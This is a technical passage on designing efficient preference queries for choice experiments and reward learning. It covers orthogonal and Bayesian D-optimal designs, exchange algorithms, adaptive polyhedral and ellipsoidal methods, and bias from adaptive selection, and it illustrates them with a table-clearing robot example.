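For yes-or-no features, the information matrix shows why these rules work. Each diagonal entry is a quarter of the number of queries whose options differ in that feature, so it is largest when there is no overlap. The determinant can't exceed the product of the diagonal entries, and it equals that product only if all the other entries are zero. This happens when every pair of features favours the same option in exactly half of the queries. In the running example, speed and care favour the same trajectory in (1, 1) and opposite trajectories in (1, −1), which is why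 this pair passed the equivalence theorem's test at zero weights. Without overlap, level balance is automatic, because every query includes both levels of every feature. Features with three or more levels need separate attention to balance, since a level that rarely appears gets an imprecise weight.

The savings can be large. Eight yes-or-no features allow 256 different options and 32,640 pairs, yet eight well-chosen pairs satisfy all the conditions.

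Deborah Street and Leonie Burgess developed a general way to construct such designs. The designer starts from an orthogonal array, a list of options in which every combination of levels of any two features appears equally often. Each option in the list becomes the first option of a query. To make the second option, the designer adds a fixed number to each feature level, returning to the lowest level after the highest. With two-level features, adding 1 reverses every feature, so the fast and careful trajectory is paired with the slow and careless one. For the robot, the method gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), each twice. According to Kessels (2006), in *Optimal Designs for the Measurement of Consumer Preferences*, Street and her co-authors first solved the case of pairs with two-level features, then extended the results to queries with more options and, by 2005, to features with any number of levels.

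These designs need no computer search, come with proofs of optimality and keep the designer's prejudices out of the queries. However, the proofs assume that all the weights are zero, which is hard to defend. In *Design efficiency for non-market valuation with choice modelling*, Scarpa and Rose (2008) argue that researchers choose features because they expect them to matter, so their weights are unlikely to be zero. In surveys that estimate what people would pay for goods without a market price, researchers can nearly always predict at least that a higher price makes an option less attractive, and they can often give a plausible range for the other weights. Scarpa and Rose regret the field's split into one school that maximizes the differences between options and another that minimizes the variance of the estimates, because each judges efficiency by its own measure.

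Orthogonality also loses much of its value once the weights are not zero. At weights of 1 and 2, the answers to (1, −1) provide more than four times as much information as the answers to (1, 1). The off-diagonal entries of the information matrix no longer cancel, so the estimates of the two weights have a correlation of 0.63 even though the features are uncorrelated in the design.

### Designing for a best guess

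A designer who has a guess at the weights can compute the information matrix at that guess and choose the queries that maximize its determinant. Statisticians call the result a locally optimal design because it is optimal only if the guess is right.

Huber and Zwerina (1996), in *The importance of utility balance in efficient choice designs*, made this approach popular in marketing. They added utility balance to the three older principles and argued that nonzero guesses lead to more efficient designs because the options in each query become closer in utility. They start from a conventional design and improve it in two ways:

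- Relabelling exchanges the names of levels throughout the design. If speed and care each have three levels, for example, "medium care" and "high care" can trade places in every query. A query whose first option was better on both features may then require a trade-off.
- Swapping exchanges the levels of one feature between the options of a single query. If the first option is fast and careful and the second is neither, swapping the levels of care gives a fast but careless option and a slow but careful one.

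Huber and Zwerina applied the method to five designs and found that it reduced the number of respondents needed for a given error by 10 to 50%. When they assumed the guesses were badly wrong, the gains were smaller but still substantial. Kessels reports that Carlsson and Martinsson reached the same conclusion about nonzero guesses in a comparison for health economics.

Swapping can miss the best design, as the robot example shows. If the guessed weights are 1 and 2, the best queries are (1, −1) and (1, 0), which have the largest determinant of any pair. Swapping cannot turn the prior-free design into this one, because it never makes two options equal on a feature where they differed. Swapping the levels of care in (1, 1) produces a second (1, −1). Both queries are then better balanced than (1, 1) was, but the determinant is zero because the design can no longer estimate the two weights separately.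 A designer who checks the determinant after each swap would reject this swap and keep the prior-free design.

Kessels tested utility balance as a goal in itself, using designs with two three-level features and one two-level feature. She measured balance by entropy, which is highest when all the options in a query are equally likely to be chosen, and averaged it over a range of weights. The most balanced designs had D-efficiencies of 38% with two-option queries and 40% with three-option queries. In eleven of the twelve two-option queries, the options differed by only one step on one feature, and comparing such similar options yields little information. The least balanced designs were far worse, with D-efficiencies below 1%. The D-optimal designs reached 72% and 74% of the maximum entropy. Kessels concluded, contrary to Huber and Zwerina, that a good design doesn't have to be as balanced as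 possible.

A wrong guess about the weights can lose more efficiency than a right one gains. In the running example, the locally optimal design for weights of 1 and 2 needs 4% fewer answers than the prior-free design if the guess is right. If the respondent instead values speed twice as much as care, with weights of 2 and 1, the same design has a D-efficiency of 76% relative to the prior-free one. Golek (2005) found in *Designs for Stated Preference Experiments* that the effect of wrong assumptions varies widely with how far the assumed weights are from the true ones.

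### Averaging over a prior

Designers seldom know the weights, but they are seldom completely ignorant of them either. They can express what they know as a prior distribution $\pi(w)$, which gives more probability to more plausible weights, and look for the design with the lowest average D-error:

$$D_B = \int \big[\det M(w)^{-1}\big]^{1/K}\, \pi(w)\, dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \big[\det M(w_r)^{-1}\big]^{1/K}.$$

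The integral has no known closed form for the usual normal prior, so a computer approximates it by drawing $R$ sets of weights from the prior and averaging the design's D-error over them. A design that minimizes this average is a Bayesian D-optimal design. The analyst can still estimate the weights by maximum likelihood afterwards, without the prior.

Suppose the designer of the robot study considers the three rows of the first table equally likely. The D-errors are then as follows.

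| Weights | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (1, −1) and (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| (1, 2) | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| (2, 4) | 31.1 | 9.5 |
| Average | 12.8 | 6.2 |

The design on the right has the lowest average of all six pairs of queries. It is never very good, but it avoids the very poor result in the third row. The ranking depends on the prior. If only the first two rows were possible, the prior-free design would have the lower average unless the designer gave weights of 1 and 2 a probability above 90%. If only the first and third rows were possible, the prior-free design would be preferable only if zero weights had a probability above 92%. Assuming zero weights does little harm when the true weights are small, but a lot when they are large.

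The worst cases strongly influence the average, as the last column of numbers suggests. Kessels works through a three-query design with three draws from a prior. The D-errors are 0.99, 5.56 and 3.93, which average 3.49. The A-errors, which sum the variances, are 4, 487 and 18, so their average of 170 is almost entirely due to one draw. A designer who makes the prior very wide to be cautious will therefore get a design that mostly protects against extreme weights.

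Sándor and Wedel (2001), in *Designing Conjoint Choice Experiments Using Managers' Prior Beliefs*, introduced this approach to choice experiments. They asked managers what weights they expected customers to have and how uncertain they were about them, then turned these beliefs into a prior. In an application with real managers, the Bayesian design gave standard errors 30 to 50% lower than a standard design, so it would need only a quarter to a half as many answers for the same precision. In simulations, their designs also did better than standard ones over a wide range of true weights.

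### Finding the design with an exchange algorithm

The robot example has so few queries that a designer can check every pair of them, but real designs involve many more. With 18 possible options, there are 153 two-option queries and about $10^{17}$ ways to choose twelve of them. Designers therefore use algorithms that start from an initial design and improve it in small steps.

Coordinate exchange, which Meyer and Nachtsheim published in 1995 for linear experiments, changes one feature of one option at a time:

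1. Fill all the queries with random feature levels and compute the criterion, such as the average D-error.
2. Take the first feature of the first option, try every other level it could have, and keep the best one if it improves the criterion.
3. Do the same for every other feature, option and query.
4. Repeat the whole pass until one goes by without any improvement.
5. Store the design, start again from new random levels, and at the end choose the best of the stored designs.

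The next table shows one pass for the robot, with guessed weights of 1 and 2. Each trajectory is written as (fast, careful). At the start, query 1 compares (1, 1) with (0, 0), query 2 compares (1, 0) with (0, 0), and the determinant is 0.0089.

| Feature changed | Options in that query after the change | Determinant | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1, option A, fast | (0, 1) against (0, 0) | 0.0206 | keep |
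| Query 1, option A, careful | (0, 0) against (0, 0) | 0 | undo |
| Query 1, option B, fast | (0, 1) against (1, 0) | 0.0387 | keep |
| Query 1, option B, careful | (0, 1) against (1, 1) | 0 | undo |
| Query 2, option A, fast | (0, 0) against (0, 0) | 0 | undo |
| Query 2, option A, careful | (1, 1) against (0, 0) | 0.0355 | undo |
| Query 2, option B, fast | (1, 0) against (1, 0) | 0 | undo |
| Query 2, option B, careful | (1, 0) against (0, 1) | 0 | undo |

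A second pass brings no improvement. The algorithm has found the best pair, (1, −1) and (1, 0), ignoring the order of the options. Unlike swapping, the algorithm can give both options in query 2 the same level of care. Kessels's D-optimal designs also contain such overlap. The levels of a feature break the minimal-overlap rule in 14% of cases with two options and 38% with three.

Coordinate exchange can also stop at a local optimum, a design that no single change improves. Suppose the guessed weights are 2 and 4 and the random start contains the queries (1, −1) and (0, 1). The determinant is 0.0019, against 0.0110 for the best pair. Turning (0, 1) into (1, 0) would reach the best pair, but this takes two changes, and whichever comes first lowers the determinant. No other single change raises it, so the algorithm stops at a design with a D-efficiency of 41%. Because it makes one change at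 a time and accepts only improvements, it can't guarantee anything better than a local optimum. The usual remedy is to restart it many times.

Simulated annealing is an alternative search method that can escape a local optimum because it sometimes accepts a worse design, especially early on. *Constructing Bayesian Optimal Designs for Discrete Choice Experiments by Simulated Annealing* (2024) applies it to Bayesian choice designs, which researchers commonly construct with coordinate exchange.

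The older modified Fedorov algorithm exchanges whole options: it tries replacing each option in the design with every candidate from a list and keeps the best. For the designs that Kessels studied, with 24 options and 18 candidates, one pass evaluates 408 changes. Coordinate exchange evaluates 120, because it tries two new levels for each three-level feature and one for the two-level feature. In her larger example, with 30 options and 120 candidates, the numbers are 3,570 and 270. The gap widens because the list of candidates grows exponentially with the number of features, while the number of single-feature changes grows in proportion to it. However, coordinate exchange assumes that the designer can combine feature levels freely, which is easy for descriptions of laptops but often impossible for robot trajectories or written responses. Exchanging whole options is the natural method when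 the options have to come from an existing pool.

Averaging over a prior multiplies the work, since each change requires computing one determinant for every draw. With 1,000 draws, the modified Fedorov algorithm took eight minutes per start on Kessels's computer. The later article *An Efficient Algorithm for Constructing Bayesian Optimal Choice Designs* describes how Kessels, Jones and colleagues cut this to three seconds. Besides coordinate exchange, they used two main shortcuts. A change to one option affects only one query's share of the information matrix, so the program updates the old calculation instead of repeating it. The program also replaces the 1,000 random draws with 20 sets of weights spread evenly around the prior mean, at a distance of about two standard deviations.

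Twenty points give a poor estimate of the average, but the algorithm only has to determine whether a change improves the design. Within one run, the rough and accurate criteria had a correlation of 0.99. Across the finished designs from different runs, the correlation was only 0.66, so the program evaluates each finished design again with the full 1,000 draws before choosing the best. The fast algorithm usually needs more starts to find the very best design, but each start is quick enough to make this practical. Kessels ran it 1,000 times and matched or beat her earlier results in every case. *Efficient Designs for Discrete Choice Experiments*, a free software package on R-universe, includes both exchange algorithms, so designers no longer have to program them.

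### Several sets of queries

If every respondent gets the same twelve-query questionnaire, the study can include at most twelve different queries. In the robot example with weights of 1 and 2, the best mixture puts 47% of the answers on (1, −1), 35% on (1, 0) and 18% on (1, 1). Giving everyone the same two queries can't reproduce these shares, but giving different people different pairs can approximate them, although the gain in this example is only about 1%.

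Sándor and Wedel found larger gains in simulations that compared one Bayesian design for everyone with several Bayesian designs spread over the respondents. Allowing more designs can't make the optimum worse, because the designer could always make them identical. For three features with three levels and a confident prior, using several designs reduced the number of respondents needed by 5 to 15% if the prior was about right, and by 35 to 55% if it was far off. Most of the benefit came from the first five or six designs. The improvement was smaller with a more uncertain prior, probably because the single Bayesian design was already more robust.

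To save computing time, Sándor and Wedel optimized each set separately, with its own small sample of about five draws per weight from the prior. Constructing five or six sets this way took only 25 to 30% of the time needed for a single design with 1,000 draws. Using several sets doesn't require anyone to answer more queries. Annotators in a reward-learning project usually work through different comparisons anyway, so there is little reason to give them all the same short list.

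### Using a pilot study

A prior can come from managers' beliefs or from a small first round of answers. Bliemer and Rose include a pilot study among the standard steps of a choice experiment, between choosing a design strategy and running the main study. The designer estimates the weights from the pilot and optimizes the remaining queries for those estimates. This is called aggregate customization because some respondents' answers determine the queries for others.

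According to Sándor and Wedel, Arora and Huber (2001) designed new queries by fitting a hierarchical Bayes model to pilot data. Such a model estimates separate weights for each person but assumes that all of these come from a common distribution. Everyone still received the same new design. Sándor and Wedel object that a pilot can be expensive, which is one reason they preferred to vary the sets of queries between people without running one.

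A pilot can also fail to give usable estimates. Suppose the designer of the robot study knows nothing about the weights, chooses the prior-free design and collects 25 answers to each query. With true weights of 1 and 2, there is a 30% chance that all 25 answers to (1, 1) favour the fast and careful trajectory. The maximum likelihood estimate then has no finite value. A weak prior on the weights solves this problem, but the designer still learns only that the sum of the weights is probably large. If the pilot gives a finite estimate, the standard errors are around 0.5 for both weights, so the estimate is too imprecise to treat as the truth. It makes more sense to use the estimate and its covariance matrix as the mean and covariance of a prior, and then look for a Bayesian design.

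The pilot answers remain useful in the final analysis, and the designer can choose the main queries to maximize the determinant of the combined information matrix from both sets of queries. The designer can repeat this process for more than one round. Scarpa and Rose describe their approach as consistent with earlier valuation studies that improved their designs as answers came in.

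## Adapting each query to earlier answers

A pilot study improves the queries for later respondents, but a computer can also adapt them to each respondent during the questionnaire. If the first answers show that the owner of the table-clearing robot cares more about breakages than about speed, the program can search for how much extra speed would make the owner accept more breakages. In such adaptive designs, unlike in fixed ones, an error in an early answer affects all later queries, and estimates can be biased because the queries depend on earlier answers.

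### Adaptive Conjoint Analysis

Adaptive Conjoint Analysis (ACA), from the survey software company Sawtooth, is a well-known early program. *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (Hauser and Toubia, 2005) reports that ACA accounted for 37% of Sawtooth's sales in 2001 and that its rule for selecting questions had not changed since the original Apple II version of the late 1970s.

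The respondent first rates how much each feature matters, which gives the program initial estimates of the weights. The program then shows pairs of products whose estimated utilities are as nearly equal as possible, within limits that keep the features balanced across the questions. The respondent marks on a scale by how much one product is better, so the answer is a number $a$ and not just a choice. The program treats this number as the utility difference plus noise and updates the weights by least squares:

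$$\hat w_{\text{new}} = \hat w + \frac{(I + X^\top X)^{-1}x}{1 + x^\top (I + X^\top X)^{-1}x}\,(a - \hat w \cdot x).$$

The rows of $X$ are the difference vectors of the earlier pairs, and the identity matrix $I$ stands for the initial ratings. The estimates change only if the answer differs from the prediction $\hat w \cdot x$.

A nearly even choice query at least has a high value of $p(1-p)$. Graded answers lack this factor, and their information matrix is proportional to $X^\top X$. As with choices, the matrix has no inverse if every pair is an exact tie. In Hauser and Toubia's simulations, ACA's questions were 26.5% less efficient than a fixed orthogonal design. In a survey about laptop bags, the response error was 16% larger for ACA's questions than for fixed ones, although some researchers had hoped that close comparisons would make people think harder and answer more accurately.

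### The polyhedral method

*Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Simester, 2004) presents an adaptive method for choice questions that treats each answer as a constraint on the weights. If the respondent picks option A, the method keeps only the weights that give A at least as much utility as the other options.

Suppose the robot's speed and care come in degrees, and the two weights are positive and scaled to add up to 1. The respondent's weights of 1 and 2 become one third for speed and two thirds for care. At the start, the weight on speed can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The first query compares a trajectory that is one unit faster with one that is one unit more careful. A respondent who makes no errors picks the careful one, so the weight on speed must be between 0 and 0.5. The next query offers three units of speed against one unit of care.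 The respondent picks the faster trajectory, so the weight must be at least 0.25. Each answer halves the range, and after ten answers it is less than 0.001 wide.

With more features, the feasible weights form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides, and each two-option query divides it with a plane. The plane should pass through the centre of the region. If a share $\pi$ of the region favours option A and all weights in the region are equally likely, the expected share that remains after the answer is $\pi^2 + (1-\pi)^2$, which is smallest at $\pi = 1/2$. The plane should also cut across the region's longest axis. Cutting a long, thin region lengthwise removes as much volume, but it does not reduce the uncertainty in the direction where it is greatest.

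The method implements these two ideas as follows:

1. Compute the analytic centre of the region, the point that maximizes the product of its distances to the sides. This calculation also gives an ellipsoid that approximates the shape of the region.
2. Find the longest axis of the ellipsoid and follow it from the centre in both directions to the edge of the region. The two end points are sets of weights that fit all the answers so far but differ strongly from each other.
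3. For each end point, find the option with the highest utility under those weights, subject to a budget. Each feature has a "price" equal to its weight at the analytic centre. Both options use up nearly the whole budget, so they have nearly equal utility at the centre, and the dividing plane passes close to it.
4. Show the two options, cut the region according to the answer, and start again.

Finding the exact longest line inside the polyhedron would require listing all its corners, which takes far too long with many features. The program draws the budget at random, and redraws it if both end points lead to the same option. For a query with four options, it uses the two longest axes, which have four end points.

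The options are tied only at the centre of the region. A respondent whose preferences lie elsewhere in the region clearly prefers one option, so a query can be easy to answer even when the program estimates that the options are tied. Toubia and colleagues call this choice balance to distinguish it from utility balance.

### Where the polyhedral method won and lost

Toubia and colleagues used a simulation to compare four ways to choose queries: at random, with an orthogonal design, with a design customized to the average weights from a pilot, and with the polyhedral method. They varied how accurately respondents answered, how much respondents differed, and how the analyst estimated the weights. In each condition, 1,000 simulated respondents each answered 16 queries. Each query had four options, described by four features with four levels each. The table gives the error of the hierarchical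 Bayes estimates as a fraction of the average size of a weight.

| Accuracy of answers | Differences between people | Random | Orthogonal | Customized | Polyhedral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Large | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Low | Small | 1.03 | 0.96 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| High | Large | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| High | Small | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.42 |

The polyhedral method had the lowest error in both conditions with accurate answers and the highest in both with inaccurate answers. When answers were accurate, it had a large advantage over the orthogonal design but only a 4 to 6% advantage over random queries. The orthogonal design gave everyone the same 16 queries, whereas random selection gave people different ones, and Toubia and colleagues think this partly explains why random queries did so well. Much of the gain over the orthogonal design may therefore have come from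 varying the queries rather than adapting them.

The analyst can also use the analytic centre as the estimate, which relies on one person's answers alone. Adaptive queries helped much more with this estimate. When answers were accurate and people differed widely, the error was 0.54 with polyhedral queries and 0.81 with random ones. This case matters for a robot that must learn a single owner's preferences.

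Toubia and colleagues also tried the method in a survey of 354 potential students for a business school that was redesigning its executive programmes. Each person answered 12 queries, each offering a choice of four programmes described by eight features. Of those who started this part of the survey, 95% finished it. Estimates from the earlier answers predicted later choices about as often as random guessing would, so the method was choosing queries whose answers it could not yet predict. The school needed to use a single method for everyone, so the survey did not compare it with other designs.

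### How a wrong answer excludes the true weights

In the robot example, the respondent has a 27% chance of wrongly picking the faster trajectory in the first query. If that happens, the program keeps only speed weights from 0.5 to 1, which excludes the true value of one third. Later queries cannot bring the estimate closer to the true value than 0.5, where speed and care count equally. The second and third queries each have the same 27% chance of error if the earlier answers are correct, so the chance of at least one error in the first three answers is 61%.

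The program cannot detect the mistake by checking for inconsistent answers, because every query divides the remaining region into parts that each contain some weights, so no answer can contradict the earlier ones. In the business school survey, the analytic centres were consistent with all 12 answers of every respondent. The method guarantees this, so it is not evidence that people answered without errors.

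In *Eliciting Consumer Preferences Using Robust Adaptive Choice Questionnaires* (2008), Abernethy, Evgeniou and colleagues simulated 500 respondents who made errors in their answers. The polyhedral estimates stopped improving after a few queries, while estimates from a method that tolerates errors kept improving through all 16. When the researchers removed the errors, the polyhedral estimates also converged to the true weights.

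### Allowing for wrong answers

The probabilistic version of the polyhedral method lowers the probability of the weights that disagree with an answer without excluding them. In Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007), *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, the respondent picks the best of $J$ options with a fixed probability $\alpha'$ and otherwise picks one of the others at random. If each option is best in an equal share of the region, the updated distribution is a mixture:

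$$\text{new belief} = \alpha \cdot (\text{old belief, cut by the answer}) + (1-\alpha)\cdot(\text{old belief}), \qquad \alpha = \frac{J\alpha' - 1}{J-1}.$$

This is the same as accepting the answer with probability $\alpha$ and ignoring it otherwise. With two options and $\alpha' = 0.73$, $\alpha$ is 0.46. If the robot's owner answers the first query wrongly, the correct half of the range keeps a probability of 27%, and later answers can raise it again.

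The number of polyhedra in the mixture doubles with each answer and reaches 65,536 after 16 answers. The program therefore processes the most probable ones until it reaches a time limit, which was one second per query in the survey described below. It averages their centres and finds the direction that best summarizes their longest axes.

In simulations with eight queries and hierarchical Bayes estimates, allowing for errors in the answers reduced estimation error by only 1 to 3% compared with the original method. When answers were accurate, adding a prior close to the true distribution of weights brought the total reduction to 10 to 11%, but a designer with a poor prior could not count on this gain.

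Toubia, Hauser and Garcia also surveyed 2,255 wine consumers in the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Each person answered two sets of queries from different methods and then ranked six cases of wine, with a chance of winning one in most countries. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings measured success:

- In Australia and New Zealand, the original polyhedral method reached 0.47 and the orthogonal design 0.43.
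- In the same two countries, the probabilistic version reached 0.48 and the customized design 0.45.
- In the United States, the probabilistic version reached 0.30 and the customized design 0.29.

These gains are small, and neither adaptive method's overall advantage was quite significant at the 5% level. A programming error assigned 204 Australians to both polyhedral methods, which allowed a direct comparison that the survey was not designed to make. The probabilistic version did better in this group, though not significantly.

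Abernethy and colleagues replaced the region with a penalty on large weights. After $n$ answers, with each difference vector $x_i$ pointing from the rejected option to the chosen one, their estimate minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (1 - x_i \cdot w)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2, \qquad \lambda = 1/n.$$

A wrong answer adds one misleading term to this sum but does not rule out any weights. The next difference vector must satisfy $x \cdot \hat w = 0$, so that the options are tied at the current estimate. Among such vectors, the program picks the direction in which the sum is flattest, because the earlier answers constrain the weights least in that direction. Like the E-criterion, this targets the longest axis of the uncertainty. The squared loss is a crude model of choice, since it penalizes weights that predict an answer very confidently even when the prediction is right. However, it lets the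 program compute each query almost instantly.

In simulations with hierarchical Bayes estimates, these robust queries produced an average of 12% less error than polyhedral queries when answers were inaccurate, and 3% less when answers were accurate. With inaccurate answers, they outperformed both the orthogonal and the customized design in only three of six comparisons. They did worst relative to fixed designs when answers were inaccurate and people were similar to each other. One questionnaire works well for everyone when people are similar.

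Abernethy and colleagues then asked 500 people to choose between digital cameras, with 125 people for each of four design methods. The robust queries gave the best predictions in eight of twelve comparisons, which covered three measures of success, early and late queries, and means and medians. They were never significantly worse than another method. The result is encouraging but not decisive, because the comparisons overlap and each group had only 125 people.

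### The ellipsoidal method

Sauré and Vielma (2019), in *Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, keep the logit model of response error and represent the current belief about the weights as a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Their method chooses the query with the lowest expected D-error after the answer, which depends on only two numbers for each query.

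Let $u = x \cdot w$ be the unknown utility difference. Under the current belief, it has mean $m = x \cdot \mu$ and variance $v^2 = x^\top \Sigma x$. The probability of each answer depends on the weights only through $u$. The answer therefore changes the distribution of $u$, and it changes the belief about the weights only as far as they are correlated with $u$. If the answer shrinks the variance of $u$ from $v^2$ to $r v^2$, the new covariance matrix is

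$$\Sigma' = \Sigma - (1-r)\,\frac{\Sigma x x^\top \Sigma}{v^2}, \qquad \text{with} \quad \det \Sigma' = r \det \Sigma .$$

The factor $r$ can differ between the two answers. Let $P_A$ and $P_B$ be their probabilities, averaged over the uncertainty about $u$. With $K$ weights, the expected D-error after the query is

$$(\det \Sigma)^{1/K}\,\big[\,P_A\, r_A^{1/K} + P_B\, r_B^{1/K}\,\big].$$

The four quantities in the brackets depend only on $m$ and $v$, and a computer can calculate them from one-dimensional integrals, however many features there are. The table gives the value of the brackets for two weights.

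| Predicted utility difference $m$ | $v = 1$ | $v = 2$ | $v = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.78 |

The best query has a small predicted difference and high uncertainty about it. When these two goals conflict, the table shows how to trade one for the other. For example, a query with a predicted difference of 4 and a standard deviation of 4 is slightly better than an exact tie with a standard deviation of 2, so a program that only looked for ties would pick the worse query.

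A simpler approximation is $r \approx 1/(1 + p(1-p)v^2)$, with $p = \sigma(m)$. It corresponds to the earlier formula for the gain from one more query, with $\Sigma$ in place of $M^{-1}$. It is too optimistic when the uncertainty is large. For a tie with $v = 4$, it gives 0.20, but the correct value is 0.47. One answer to such a query can at best reveal the sign of $u$, which leaves $1 - 2/\pi$, or 36%, of the variance. Sauré and Vielma still obtained almost identical results when they chose queries with the approximation, presumably because it ranks the queries in much the same order.

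After each answer, the program replaces the exact belief with a normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance. An optimization program then searches for the next query, and each search took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average. The search optimizes each query as if it were the last. Planning the whole questionnaire would be better in principle, but the number of possible answer sequences grows too fast.

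In the simulations, each person had 12 weights and answered 16 two-option queries. When answers were inaccurate and people differed widely, the ellipsoidal method had an error of 0.76 after the last query, compared with 0.97 for the polyhedral method and 0.94 for its probabilistic version, with the same Bayesian estimate used for all three. It correctly predicted 82% of new choices, compared with 76% and 77%. After four queries, its error was only 7 to 8% lower than that of the other two. It kept most of its advantage when the assumed average weights were wrong.

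These comparisons tested the program only against adaptive methods, not fixed designs. The methods included a robust one by Bertsimas and O'Hair but not the one by Abernethy and colleagues. The simulated respondents followed the logit model exactly. The results are good evidence that the program handles random errors better than the polyhedral methods, but it had not yet been tested with real respondents.

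### Gambles and rewards without fixed features

The same calculation works for queries about risky options. A von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function gives each outcome a number such that a person prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Expected utility is a weighted sum, with the outcomes' probabilities as features and their utilities as weights, so the model in this report's first pages applies unchanged to choices between gambles.

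Suppose the robot's owner can choose either a slow but careful run for certain, with a utility of 2, or a gamble. The gamble gives a fast and careful run, with a utility of 3, with probability $q$, and otherwise a slow and careless run, with a utility of 0. The difference in expected utility is $3q - 2$, so the owner is indifferent at $q = 2/3$. A program could search for this point by halving the range of $q$ after each answer, but one wrong answer would permanently exclude the point from the range. A program that keeps a normal distribution over the utilities can instead use $m$ and $v$ to choose $q$. Both methods assume that people weigh outcomes by their stated probabilities, which they often do not.

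A Gaussian process removes the need for a fixed list of features. It is a probability distribution over whole reward functions, under which the rewards of any finite set of options have a joint normal distribution. Similar options have strongly correlated rewards, so an answer about one pair of trajectories also gives information about others that resemble them. If $k(A,B)$ is the covariance between the rewards of options A and B, the variance of their difference is

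$$v^2 = k(A,A) + k(B,B) - 2k(A,B),$$

and $m$ is the difference between their mean rewards. For a finite list of candidates, the derivation above applies with the rewards of the candidates in place of the weights. Two nearly identical trajectories make a poor query even if both rewards are very uncertain, because $v$ is then close to zero.

### Why adaptive selection can bias estimates

Hauser and Toubia simulated 1,000 respondents who each answered 20 of ACA's graded questions. Every respondent had the same ten weights, from 10 to 100, and the errors in their answers averaged zero. Least squares still overestimated every weight on average. The percentage error was largest for the weight of 10, which had an average estimate of 11.8 (18% too high). The average estimate for the weight of 100 was 111.6 (12% too high).

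If every weight were off by the same percentage, the error would cancel out of their ratios, but an error that varies in percentage terms does not. The second-smallest weight in the simulation was for a $30 price difference. Its estimate was 18% too high, so the estimated willingness to pay for the most valuable feature was $142 instead of $150. A company that could add this feature for $145 would have wrongly left it out.

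The cause is a form of the winner's curse. In an auction for an oil field, the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated its value the most. Similarly, ACA searches many possible pairs for the one with the smallest estimated utility difference. Each estimate contains some error, and the smallest estimate is likely to be too small. On average, the respondent then reports a larger difference than predicted, and the update tends to raise the weights.

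The robot example shows this with two questions. The first asks how much the respondent prefers a slow but careful run to a fast but careless one. The answer is $w_{\text{care}} - w_{\text{speed}} + e$, where the error $e$ averages zero. The second asks about the feature that seems to matter less given that answer, because that comparison is closer to a tie.

- If the first answer is positive, the second question is about speed alone, and its answer is an unbiased estimate of that weight. The program adds the first answer to it to estimate the weight on care. But it only takes this path when $e$ is greater than $w_{\text{speed}} - w_{\text{care}}$, and such errors are positive on average, so the estimate for care is too high.
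- If the first answer is negative, the second question is about care alone. The program subtracts the first answer from the result to estimate the weight on speed. The error $e$ must have been strongly negative, so the estimate for speed is too high.

Averaged over both cases, each weight has the same upward bias,

$$\int_{w_{\text{speed}} - w_{\text{care}}}^{\infty} e\, f(e)\, de ,$$

where $f$ is the density of the error. An equal bias is a larger percentage of the smaller weight. With weights of 1 and 2 and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the bias is 0.24. The average estimates are 1.24 and 2.24, which makes care look 1.8 times as important as speed instead of twice.

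Hauser and Toubia checked this explanation in several ways. In a second simulation, ACA's estimates were too high by 4.2 on average, with true weights between 0 and 100. The bias disappeared when the program stopped looking for ties, and also when they kept the same questions but drew new errors for the answers, so that the questions no longer depended on those errors. The bias grew over roughly the first 20 questions and then levelled off.

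Differences between people cause a separate bias in the opposite direction. Suppose people answer without error and both weights vary independently and uniformly within $\delta$ of the same average. Each person's second question concerns the feature that matters less to them, so the answers average $\delta/3$ below the true mean. When Hauser and Toubia let the weights vary and estimated a single set for everyone, the estimates were 41% too low. The two biases need not cancel, because their sizes depend on different factors.

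The evidence is more reassuring for choice queries. Hauser and Toubia found no significant difference in bias between polyhedral queries and a fixed orthogonal design. Their test, described in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis Technical Appendix*, used 200 simulated respondents, one level of accuracy and hierarchical Bayes estimates, so it does not rule out bias in other adaptive methods.

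### When an analyst can ignore the selection rule

Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007) replied in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing* that the dependence between answers and queries does not matter for an analysis that follows the likelihood principle. According to this principle, the likelihood function contains all the information the data provide about the weights. Bayesian analysis follows this principle automatically.

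The argument takes one line of algebra. Let $h_{n-1}$ be all the queries and answers before query $n$, and let $s(x_n \mid h_{n-1})$ be the probability that the program then selects $x_n$. The probability of the whole questionnaire is

$$\prod_{n} s(x_n \mid h_{n-1})\; P(y_n \mid x_n, w).$$

The program chooses each query using only the earlier queries and answers, so $s$ does not depend on the weights. It multiplies the likelihood by a constant, which changes neither the maximum likelihood estimate nor the posterior distribution. An analyst should therefore draw the same conclusions from a given set of queries and answers whether a program adapted the queries or someone wrote them in advance.

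This is consistent with the simulations. In the two-question example, the biased estimates are also the maximum likelihood estimates, and no data are missing. Bias is the average error over many repetitions of the survey with the same true weights, whereas a posterior distribution describes the weights given the one set of answers actually observed. If the prior and the model are correct, the true weights average 1.2 across all cases with a posterior mean of 1.2, with or without adaptive queries. Least-squares estimates from a few answers per person have no such guarantee.

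Adaptive selection can bias the estimates if the analyst leaves out data that the program used to select queries. ACA uses each respondent's initial ratings to select queries, but the simulation with 1,000 respondents excluded those ratings from the estimates. The selection of queries then contains information about the respondent that the model leaves out. For example, if the program asks mostly about care when someone has rated care highly, the people who receive those queries will tend to value care more than average. An analyst who discards the ratings and uses the population's average weights as the prior for these people will tend to underestimate how much they value care. Toubia, Hauser and Garcia avoided this in the wine survey by using the initial ratings both to select queries and to estimate the weights.

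However, keeping the ratings does not remove the bias of least squares over repeated surveys. The second simulation used ACA's own estimation method, which counts the ratings as data, and the estimates were still too high.

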